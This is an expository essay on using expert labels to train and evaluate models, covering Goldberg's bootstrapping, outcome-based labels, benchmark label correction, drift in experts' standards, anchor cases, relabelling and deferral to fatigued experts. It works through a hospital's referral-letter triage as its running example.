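- The specialist wanted to give this letter exactly the label it got.

The third explanation is absurd, but it fits every label the specialist will ever give. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out, because explanations in which nobody ever makes a mistake are among the simplest. They also show that a person who pursues a goal well behaves identically to one who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible, and that the two descriptions are about equally simple. Hosseini's method has the same ambiguity. Reversing the goal and every trust value leaves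 all the predictions unchanged, so the method can identify the right version only by assuming that most experts are reliable.

An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them. A hospital can write down its own assumptions before it looks at the disputed letters. For example, it could count a label as an error if the specialist withdraws it after a colleague points out the jaw pain. If the specialist keeps the label and explains that other patients need the appointment more, the dispute is about priorities, and the department has to settle it with a policy.

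Repeated questions can remove some of the noise first. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes testing whether people give the same answer at a later date, when the wording changes, and when the options appear in a different order. It then divides the variation in answers into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(r)=\text{Var}_{\text{artifact}}+\text{Var}_{\text{preference}}$$

Some of the conflict between labels comes from experts who contradict themselves, and the rest comes from experts who are consistent but differ from one another. Consistent answers can still be wrong. A specialist who has always believed that jaw pain is a dental matter will give the same answer every time, however the case is worded, so the error will look like a different view of which patients should come first.

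## Whether a model trained on experts can do better than they do

A model trained only on specialists' labels can sort letters more accurately than the specialists do. If they mislabel letters only occasionally and by accident, the model's most probable answer is still the right one.

### Goldberg's argument

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, argued that this can happen whenever experts predict something from a set of scores. The argument has four premises:

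1. An expert weighs the evidence by a policy that is at least partly right.
2. Boredom, fatigue and distraction make the expert apply the policy inconsistently, and these random lapses can only lower accuracy.
3. A simple formula fitted to the expert's past judgments keeps most of the policy and always gives the same answer to the same case.
4. The parts of the policy that the formula can't express are worth less than the consistency it adds.

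If all four are true, the formula is more accurate than the expert, even though it was fitted without any outcome data. The fourth premise is the uncertain one, and Goldberg tested it on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient appeared. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight per score, then measured how well the formula's ratings correlated with the patients' diagnoses and how well the psychologist's own ratings did.

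The lens equation splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_{\text{judge}}=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- *R*<sub>e</sub> is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis.
- *R*<sub>s</sub> is how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the psychologist's ratings.
- *G* is the correlation between those two sums, so it shows how close the psychologist's weighting is to the best one.
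- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it captures any insight that a weighted sum can't express.

The fitted formula is perfectly predictable from the scores, so *R*<sub>s</sub> becomes 1 and the second term disappears:

$$r_{\text{model}}=G\,R_e$$

Across all the patients, *G* averaged 0.68 and *R*<sub>e</sub> was 0.46, so the typical formula reached 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The typical psychologist reached 0.28. With *R*<sub>s</sub> at 0.77 and *C* at 0.08, the difference breaks down as

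$$G R_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}=0.072-0.046=0.026$$

Consistency therefore added 0.072, but the formula lost 0.046 by missing some of the experts' real insight. The fourth premise held, though narrowly. A language model can represent more complicated policies than a weighted sum can, so it should lose less of that insight. With few training cases, however, it may also memorise the experts' lapses.

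The formulas beat 25 of the 29 psychologists. They still did better in 72% of comparisons when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them against the psychologists on the rest.

### How large the gain is

| Method | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
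| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula derived from diagnoses | 0.44 |

Averaging the psychologists' ratings helped more than modelling one psychologist. Like a majority vote, an average cancels out individual lapses, and here it also cancelled out quirks in how each psychologist weighted the evidence. Because the average was already consistent, fitting a formula to it only lost some of the psychologists' insight.

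But asking 29 people about every patient is impractical. A formula fitted to their average judgment needs no further opinions and still beats the typical psychologist. The hospital could benefit similarly from training one model on all its specialists' letters, provided the letters reach them more or less at random. Imitating only the best specialist might work even better, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best judge without knowing the right answers.

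Greater consistency cannot raise the formula's accuracy above *G* × *R*<sub>e</sub>. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weigh it wrongly too.

Later studies found gains of about the same size for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, including medical diagnosis, sales forecasts and predictions of violence. Formulas fitted to people's judgments raised the correlation with the right answer by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but 0.03 for experts, and the 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks in which the formulas did better, but their table shows gains in 35, losses in 11 and no difference in six.

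Correcting for measurement error and similar distortions raised the estimated gain to 0.23 on a subset of 44 tasks, and experts then gained more than novices. That estimate is what the gain would be if judgments and outcomes were measured without error, so an organisation should expect something closer to the uncorrected figure. Kaufmann and Wittmann also left out studies in which the judges received feedback. Experts who regularly learn how their cases turned out may be more consistent, which would leave a model less room to improve on them.

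### Learning from outcomes instead

Goldberg proposed modelling experts only where outcomes are missing or unreliable. The rival view is that a model should learn directly from outcomes where they exist. Experts usually make decisions to achieve something else, such as catching a disease in time, and a model trained on the result doesn't have to copy their mistakes. In Goldberg's data, the formula derived from diagnoses scored 0.44, against 0.33 for the one fitted to the average psychologist. The test somewhat favoured the formula derived from diagnoses, since the diagnoses were themselves clinicians' expert judgments.

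Bail decisions provide a larger test with real outcomes. American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and by law the decision depends on what a defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model to predict this from past cases. According to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), the data covered the cases of 758,027 defendants in New York City, and the outcomes were failure to appear in court and rearrest.

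The researchers couldn't directly compare the model's choices with the judges' because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reach judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants a lenient judge had released, have the model pick some of them to jail, and compare the result with a stricter judge's.

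In this simulation, the model's choices either reduced crime by up to 24.8% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the jail population by 42.0% with no increase in crime. No court used the model, and real judges might have overruled it, so these figures are estimates of what was possible.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on the judges' decisions instead of the outcomes. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that this model too would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Goldberg's effect therefore appeared in a far larger set of decisions with serious consequences. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were informative. The judges had information the model lacked, such as the defendant's manner in court, but on balance it didn't improve their decisions.

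Training a model on outcomes can also capture something the experts' categories omit. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. American researchers trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays, labeling each with the patient's own pain score instead of the radiologist's grade. On 11,320 X-rays from other patients, the network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

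The difference was greater when it came to explaining why Black patients in the sample reported much worse pain than others, which had puzzled doctors. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of that gap, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%, so a good part of the extra pain was related to something visible in the knee that the grades had missed. The network's predictions accounted for less of the gap when its training set had no Black patients. Pain is a patient's report and not a later event, and most of its variation remained unexplained. The result also doesn't show that surgery would help the patients the network picked out.

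A network that reproduces the radiologists' scale is less likely to detect such things. In *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation*, clinicians and a network graded the knees of 359 people in their seventies on the same scale. Among women, the network's grades identified those with pain or impaired movement about as well as the clinicians' grades did, but no better.

### What outcomes leave out

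Four problems can make outcomes worse labels than expert decisions.

Outcomes can take years to arrive. For child-abuse hotline calls, agencies train models on whether a child enters foster care within 730 days of the call. A model trained on complete outcomes therefore learns from cases at least two years old, while the call worker's decision is available the same day.

Results are also missing for many cases because of the selective labels problem. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* shows in theory how experts' inconsistency, which Goldberg treated as a pure loss, can help a model that learns from results. If recruiters always rejected a certain kind of applicant, nobody would find out how such applicants perform. When recruiters sometimes hire one anyway, the results can show that the prejudice was wrong. According to the paper, this should reduce bias but only rarely eliminate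 it.

Treatment changes outcomes too. Suppose the hospital trained its model to predict which patients will lose their sight. Specialists see patients with a headache and jaw pain quickly and give them steroids, so few of them go blind. The model would learn that letters describing these symptoms are fairly safe and might mark them routine. Training on experts' decisions avoids this problem, because the label records that the specialist thought the patient needed help.

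The fourth problem is that an outcome may capture only part of what a decision is for. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a health programme that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Black patients in the United States often have lower medical costs than white patients with similar needs, so the model could rank healthier white patients above sicker Black ones. In child welfare, a model trained on foster care placements may miss children who are at risk but could stay at home with support. *From Arraignment to Resolution* makes a related objection to research on criminal courts, that predicting a single outcome obscures how decisions accumulate over a case.

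How serious these problems are depends on the decision. Bail is well suited to using outcomes, because the law ties the decision to the defendant's behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked some aims that the model might have ignored. They found that it could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic people. *Man and machine* cites a reanalysis by Rambachan (2024) that assumed less about what judges want. The reanalysis still found that decisions improved when a model replaced judges in the cases where they made systematic mistakes.

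Sorting referral letters is a much less favourable case. Treatment affects nearly every outcome, and specialists must also weigh one patient's need against another's. The hospital would have reason to use outcomes for some letters and the specialists' decisions for others.

### Following experts where they are consistent

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to divide the cases. Their method uses experts' decisions as labels where the experts appear to agree, and outcomes elsewhere. It works even if only one expert handled each case:

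1. Train a first model to predict the experts' decision from the case record.
2. Pick out the cases where this model gives one decision a probability above 95%. If the probabilities are accurate, experts nearly always make that decision in such cases.
3. Check that the prediction doesn't depend on one expert. If a single call worker handles most night calls, that worker's habits could look like general agreement.
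4. Use the expert's decision as the label for the cases that pass, and the outcome as the label for the rest.
5. Train the final model on these combined labels.

The third step is to calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more in training. A case passes if the influence is spread across many experts who mostly shift the prediction in the same direction, or if no expert has much influence.

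The method automatically sets aside cases in which experts acted on information that isn't in the record. For example, specialists marked 20% of the headache letters urgent because of what they learned by telephone, so the first model can't predict either decision with 95% confidence, and the method uses outcomes instead. In cases that experts always screen out, no outcome exists and weighting can't help, but their consistent decision can serve as the label.

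De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014, before the county began to use a risk model. They used placement in foster care as the training outcome. To see what that outcome missed, they kept two other records out of training: whether a social worker confirmed the allegation and whether the family was offered services.

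Among investigated calls, a model trained on the call workers' decisions was much better than one trained on placements at giving high scores to confirmed cases and those that led to services, but much worse at identifying future placements. The model trained on combined labels was considerably better than the placement model for confirmed cases and services, and predicted placements about as well. It also made little difference to the racial mix of the highest-scoring calls. Black children were involved in 50.0% of the top quarter of calls, compared with 48.8% for the placement model and 51.9% for the model trained on call workers' decisions.

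This is good evidence that the workers recognised risks missing from placement data. But social workers from the same system decided whether to confirm an allegation and offer services, so those two records also reflect professional judgment. If call workers and social workers share a mistaken idea of which families are at risk, a model that copies it will still score well on this test.

The method assumes that experts are right when they are consistent. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are at least as accurate overall as outcomes alone if experts' decisions in the consistent cases match the real goal at least as often as outcomes do. The data can't show whether that condition is true, because nobody has recorded the real goal.

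They used simulations to see what happens when it fails. The simulated experts decided which emergency patients needed priority. The outcome was admission to hospital, which covered only some of the patients who needed priority. The table shows AUROC for identifying the patients who really needed it.

| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Experts only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable for most patients, guess for the rest | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
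| Half turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method withstood even severe bias as long as the experts did not always act on it, because their agreement on decisions about women then stayed below 95%. When the bias was universal, the method treated it as expertise. Goldberg's formulas have the same limit, since they remove only the errors that experts make inconsistently.

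A partial check is to compare how often the combined model and the outcome model select each group. In the last simulation, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points between the two models, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other simulations of bias against women. A large shift needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove bias, because correcting an unfair outcome would also change who gets selected.

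### Correcting the reference answers

When a question has a definite answer, an organisation can also check the labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) did this for MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions that ask for a medical risk score based on a patient's notes. Its reference answers came from software rather than doctors. GPT-4 had extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and short programs had calculated the scores.

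Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review each of the 1,047 test answers five times, and counted an answer as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. Then they had the same model recalculate each score from the notes without seeing the original answer, and generally kept a new answer only if four of five runs agreed. The review flagged 26.6% of the original answers, and the recalculation suggested that at least 27.3% were wrong or belonged to questions with no valid answer. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused albumin, a blood protein, with haemoglobin. In another, the question called for correcting for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

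Three physicians then divided up 50 of the most disputed cases and worked out the scores. The new answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases, and the original answers did in 10. The review greatly improved the labels where the two sets differed most, though 13 new answers still disagreed with a physician's. It couldn't detect errors that the old and new answers shared, and all five runs could misread a scoring rule in the same way.

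To see how much the errors affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones.

| Test | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases scored by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases scored by the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

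Both copies had started at 28% on the physicians' cases. The second test favours the copy trained on new labels, because the same process produced the test's labels and that copy's training labels. On other medical tests, that copy's advantage shrank to about one percentage point, so better labels mainly improved performance on the task they were made for.

The first copy, trained on the original answers, also did better than those answers on the physicians' cases, where they were right only 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues had chosen these cases because the original answers looked wrong, and most of the labels the model trained on were probably right. It could learn the usual scoring rules from the correct labels and apply them to cases where GPT-4 had made mistakes, so the result is weak evidence that a model can do better than labels that are mostly wrong.

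### What expert labels can still teach

Ye and colleagues tested four leading AI models in February 2026 and found that an older answer key understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. Training such a model to match those answers would teach it mistakes. The faulty answers came from an older model, so this result doesn't show AI correcting doctors. But an answer key written by experts would cause the same problem wherever a model had become more accurate than those experts.

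An organisation that measures only agreement with its experts wouldn't notice if a model did better than they do. Suppose specialists sort 90% of letters correctly into two categories and a model sorts 95% correctly, with independent errors. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.05), which is 86% of the time. A model that copied all the specialists' decisions, including their mistakes, would score 100% on agreement but sort only 90% of letters correctly.

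For questions whose answers can be checked, experts make better use of their time by reviewing cases where a capable model disagrees with the label, plus a random sample of the others, than by labelling everything from scratch. The physicians who settled the disputed risk scores worked on only 50 of the 1,047 test questions.

Other labels record what an organisation wants, which can't be inferred from general knowledge, even by a more capable model. At Bridgewater, leading models with carefully written instructions still matched investors' judgments less often than a weaker model trained on corrected labels. Whether a news article matters to the fund depends on its investors, so they can't all be wrong about it the way doctors can all be wrong about jaw pain. But any one investor can still misjudge an article when busy, and a model can apply the investors' standard more consistently than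 they do.

Many decisions combine both kinds of question. A later biopsy may help to establish whether the seventy-year-old woman has giant cell arteritis, but whether she should get the week's last urgent appointment ahead of someone else depends on the department's priorities. The hospital could store separate labels for diagnosis and priority, correct the diagnosis when test results arrive, and leave the priority to its specialists.

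## When experts' standards change

Specialists' priorities can change too. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's specialists marked 30% of letters urgent last year and 36% this year, and the model now agrees with them less often. At least four changes could explain this.

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases arrive | A clinic for older people opens nearby and refers more patients with headaches | The old labels are still right. Retrain only if the model handles the new letters badly |
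| The correct answer changes | A new guideline makes a headache with jaw pain urgent even if eyesight is normal | Relabel the old letters it covers, then retrain |
| Experts apply the old standard differently | After a missed case, specialists mark borderline headaches urgent, though the policy is the same | Neither, until the department decides which threshold it wants |
| New experts replace old ones | Two consultants retire, and their successors come from a hospital that marks more letters urgent | Neither, until the department compares the newcomers' decisions with its policy |

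The share of letters marked urgent depends on the mix of letters, *p*(*x*), and on how specialists answer each kind of letter, *p*(*y* | *x*). Suppose 25% of letters are about headaches, and specialists mark 60% of headache letters and 20% of the others urgent, which gives 30% overall. The share rises to 36% if headache letters grow to 40% of the total. It also rises to 36% if the mix stays the same and specialists start marking 84% of headache letters urgent.

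*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) points out that changes with different causes can look the same in the data but need different remedies. An apparent change in the patients may only be a change in what doctors record. In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk*, the recorded frequency of features such as irregular margins shifted between patients seen before 2019 and those seen later, while the share with cancer stayed at about 21–22%. The paper attributes the shift to doctors' gradual adoption of EU-TIRADS, a European system for describing thyroid nodules.

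### Evidence that judgement moves

People revise their criteria while applying them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. One participant gave some answers a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

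Shankar and colleagues doubt that grading criteria ever settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. But their participants graded an unfamiliar task in a single session, so the study is better evidence about how people form a standard than about how specialists abandon one. The study does give good reason to distrust the first labels from any new labelling project.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 experienced researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, with a median gap of 23 days. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one taken from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The idea from the paper was the same both times, and the researchers didn't know it would return.

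The raters' overall scores for the repeated idea, out of 10, had an ICC of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). For the eight qualities they rated, agreement between rounds ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for acceptability. One person's overall score would have to change by about 4.4 points to stand out from ordinary inconsistency. The average score rose by 0.44 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The weight of each quality in the overall score didn't change detectably either. The study is therefore strong evidence of occasion noise but only weak evidence of drift.

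Between the rounds, the researchers fitted an AI evaluator to the first-round scores and had it choose the AI ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea turned that gain into a loss of 0.16 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to one round of ratings produced only a temporary gain. However, the interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain, because a single repeated idea per person gives a noisy measure of how their scoring changed. The tuning may have worked, or the scorers may have become more generous, a possibility that the uncorrected scores alone would not have revealed.

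### Anchor cases

Anchor cases are a fixed set of cases that experts label again at intervals. Testing companies do this with exam answers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes trend scoring, in which people who score a later exam also rescore answers from an earlier one. Scorers may behave differently if they know they are being checked, so it is common to mix answers that experts have already scored into the ordinary work, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*.

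Suppose the hospital has 200 anchor letters, 60 of which specialists originally marked urgent. A year later, the specialists label the letters again and change ten labels, or 5%. If specialists normally repeat 95% of their own decisions, inconsistency alone would produce about ten changes, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number.

| Routine to urgent | Urgent to routine | Urgent share of anchors | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
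|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 30% | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 0 | 35% | 0.2% |

The last column treats each change as equally likely to go in either direction, which is reasonable if the old and new labels each come from a single reading. If a panel had agreed on the old labels, random mistakes in the new ones would change more letters from routine to urgent than from urgent to routine, because there are more routine letters.

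Ten changes in one direction would be clear evidence of drift. If the anchors are typical of 10,000 letters a quarter, the specialists are now asking for about 500 additional urgent appointments a quarter. The drift can also be concentrated in one kind of letter, which an average wouldn't show. If all ten changes fall among 25 headache letters, specialists have changed 40% of their headache decisions and none of the others. A model that reproduces the old labels perfectly would now score 95% on the anchors, even though it hasn't become any worse.

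Small sets of anchors miss many changes in standards. If 5% of the judgements on 40 letters change, that is only two changes, which would go in the same direction half the time by chance. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One person gave the same label on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67. For the label "annoying", one person made three changes in one direction and four in the other, which suggests noise. The other made only two changes, both towards "annoying", which is too few to establish drift, even though this person's rate of "annoying" labels among some of the papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second.

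Anchors help separate the four kinds of change. If the urgent share rises among new letters but the anchors keep their labels, the incoming letters have changed. If anchor labels change only for letters that a new guideline covers, the correct answer has probably changed. If anchor labels change without a new guideline, the hospital can compare specialists to see whether everyone has shifted or only the newcomers differ. Long-serving specialists may also have shifted from reading the model's suggestions.

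*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that raw agreement on rescored cases can mislead, depending on how researchers selected the cases. Suppose specialists repeat 98% of their routine labels and 88% of their urgent ones. Agreement is 93% on a set with equal numbers of each, but 95% on the hospital's real mix of 70% routine and 30% urgent. Reweighting the rescored cases to match the real mix corrects the difference.

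### Tracking agreement over time

An organisation can also track agreement between a model and a fixed set of expert labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a sample log in which an AI labeller's kappa with a human consensus falls from 0.61 in August to 0.58 in October, which passes, and to 0.53 in November, which triggers a warning. Because the human labels are fixed, the fall must come from the model. If the model is instead compared with specialists' latest decisions, a fall may come from changes in the model, the specialists' standards, or both.

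Frequent checks for changes make false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested ways to detect changes in an AI judge's scoring. A standard test, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. A method that limits the total risk of false alarms, however often someone checks, raised one in 3%. A hospital that ran a standard test at the 5% level once a quarter would still have about a 19% chance of a false alarm each year.

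Detecting small shifts also requires many anchors. Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient version and detected the change in 7% of runs when using 50 anchors and rescoring one for every 20 new items. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, Li detected it in 100% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another. An AI judge can easily rescore anchors that often, but doing so would take up much of a specialist's day. So a hospital can realistically expect to detect large shifts, or small ones after a long delay.

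### Old and new labels on identical cases

Medicine has some long-run comparisons because laboratories keep tissue samples for decades. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read skin samples from 20 years earlier without seeing the original diagnoses. They classified about a third of the samples originally diagnosed as atypical moles as melanoma. According to *Not Your Mother’s Melanoma*, re-reading rarely changed a melanoma to a benign diagnosis, and some pathologists reversed their own earlier diagnoses. Random inconsistency wouldn't be so one-sided, and turnover among pathologists can't explain why some reversed their own diagnoses.

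Prostate cancer grading has a similar history, but the cause is harder to identify. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* reviews a study of biopsies from 1990–92. A specialist re-read them in 2002–04 and gave a higher score to 171 of the 454 that had been given a Gleason score of 6, a low grade of cancer. The original readers may not have been prostate specialists, so differences in expertise, as well as changing standards, could explain the higher scores.

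### Dating and relabelling

The easiest precaution is to store each label with the guideline in force at the time. Pathologists revised the rules for grading prostate cancer in 2005, 2014 and 2019 (*Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*), so the same grade can mean different things in different years. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes marking each record with the policy version and recording which old category each new one came from. A hospital that splits "urgent" into "this week" and "this month" can then still count both as urgent when it compares years.

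Software can date a decision almost instantly when it is made, but dating it later may be impossible. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* explains that the database's owners shifted each patient's dates to protect privacy, so researchers can't match records to changes in protocol. Doctors also adopt new guidelines gradually, so a specialist may not have followed the one in force at the time. The hospital should therefore also record who made each decision.

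Relabelling corrects old cases directly and keeps them available for training, and it can be limited to the cases affected by the change. In *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, the researchers added a second arbitrator in November 2016 for X-rays that the first had judged negative for the kind of pneumonia under study. The second arbitrator also re-read earlier X-rays with that result, but no others. If the hospital's new guideline affects 2,000 of 40,000 stored letters, re-reading those at two minutes each would take 67 hours, while re-reading the whole archive would take more than 1,300.

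Software can update some old labels if the record includes the underlying findings. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heart failure, whose categories depend on the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The thresholds have changed, so labels from ten years ago may no longer fit, but a program could recalculate them from the stored measurements. Findings may also be more stable than categories. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. This was only one expert, and myths are very different from medical cases, but the result is a reason to store findings such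 as "jaw pain, normal eyesight" alongside the label "urgent".

Some old letters won't contain the information needed to apply the new guideline, and specialists can't relabel those reliably. People who re-read old cases may also know what happened next. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* warns of hindsight bias in such reviews, so specialists should see only the original letter, without the old label or the outcome.

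### Weighting recent cases and removing old ones

If relabelling is too expensive, engineers can give recent cases more weight, for example by multiplying a case's weight by 0.8 for every quarter of its age. This rule needs no expert time, but it discounts old letters about knees even if only a guideline about headaches has changed. It does the most harm where cases are scarce. Suppose three letters a quarter describe giant cell arteritis. After five years the hospital has 60, but with these weights, estimates about the disease are only as precise as they would be with about 26 equally weighted letters. If the hospital deleted everything more than a year old, it would have 12 letters.

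It is better to remove old cases only when they are wrong under the new standard and can't be relabelled. Deleting them from the archive doesn't remove what the current model learned from them. Porter and colleagues describe retraining from scratch without the unwanted cases as the most reliable remedy, but for large models it can take days or weeks. Faster methods adjust the existing model, often in hours, but they may leave much of the old learning in place or remove knowledge that the organisation meant to keep. For example, a skin cancer model that unlearned one group's melanoma cases might do worse on other patients with similar skin.

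How much an update damages a model's other abilities depends heavily on the method. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) updated a small model with current cancer guidelines. The base model scored 0.247 on a separate test of general clinical conversations. Two methods that edit specific facts in the weights reduced this to 0.099 and 0.087. Fine-tuning did much less damage, with scores from 0.237 to 0.263 depending on how the researchers wrote the training questions. The best format grouped similar cases with a shared list of answers, so the model had to learn what distinguished them.

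An outdated test can make a successful update look like forgetting. The best version's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer questions with an old answer key, but rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung cancer cases labelled by current standards. The hospital therefore has to relabel its held-out letters by current standards before using them to decide whether to release a new version.

### Deferring to experts whose reliability changes

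Experts' reliability can also change within a day, while the correct answers stay the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their method decides case by case whether the model or the expert should answer. At time *t*, it aims to pass case *x* to the expert if

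$$P_t(\text{expert is right}\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_y P(y\mid x)$$

A case should go to the expert when the expert's accuracy is higher than the probability of the most likely answer, which the model has to estimate. If that probability is 85%, the case should go to an expert who is 90% accurate in the morning but stay with the model once the expert's accuracy falls to 80%. The method estimates the expert's accuracy from the time and from whether the expert was right on recent cases.

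Mou and colleagues compared it with a standard method that ignores time.

| Task | Source of the expert's drift | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Accuracy curves of three real annotators | 90.4–93.9% | 93.7–94.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Published fatigue curves, rescaled and amplified | AUROC 0.77–0.79 | AUROC 0.81–0.84 |
| Abusive tweets | Three invented curves | 90.7–93.0% | 92.1–93.9% |

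All the experts in the table were simulated. The researchers exaggerated the radiologists' drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain on X-rays is probably larger than a hospital would see. They also replayed 200 actual answers from each of the three annotators, and accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The smallest gain could be due to chance. They haven't tested the method with working clinicians.

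Most of the benefit on photographs came from learning each annotator's usual pattern over a session. Withholding all information about recent mistakes lowered the score by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might get much of the same benefit by not scheduling difficult letters for the end of a shift. The method assumes that the correct answers don't change, so it can't help when a new guideline changes them. If it rarely sends cases to a tired expert, it may also fail to detect when the expert has recovered.

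### Whether newer practice is better

Anyone who relabels old cases, gives them less weight or removes them is assuming that the newer standard is better. That assumption is often reasonable when a guideline changes because of new evidence, but less clearly so when practice shifts by itself.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the assumption. In the study, 25 people labelled dialogues for techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again, and on average they kept about 65% of their labels for each technique. A large model scored 0.536 for overlap with the test labels when it saw 30 examples with the later labels, and 0.521 when it saw them with the earlier labels. A small fine-tuned model gained even less.

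But the test labels came from the middle batch, and after the first 30 dialogues the annotators had attended a session to clarify the instructions. The later labels may have matched the test labels better because both were made after that session, whether or not the later labels were more accurate.

*Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* reports that pathologists' thresholds for diagnosing melanoma have fallen over time, so they now diagnose more borderline growths as early melanoma. Nearly half of the skin pathologists in one survey thought that melanoma in situ, the earliest stage, was overdiagnosed. Specialists also gave the same samples more severe diagnoses than general pathologists did, and those who saw more such cases gave even more severe ones. A model trained on the newest labels from the busiest specialists would learn the lowest threshold, which may not be the most accurate.

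Results within each category can also improve without any patient doing better. Suppose 90 of 100 patients with low-grade cancer survive, and 60 of 100 with high-grade cancer. Pathologists then move 20 of the sicker low-grade patients, of whom 15 survive, into the high-grade group. Survival rises from 90% to 94% in the low-grade group and from 60% to 62.5% in the high-grade group, yet the same 150 people survive. Butler and colleagues call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, its usual name.

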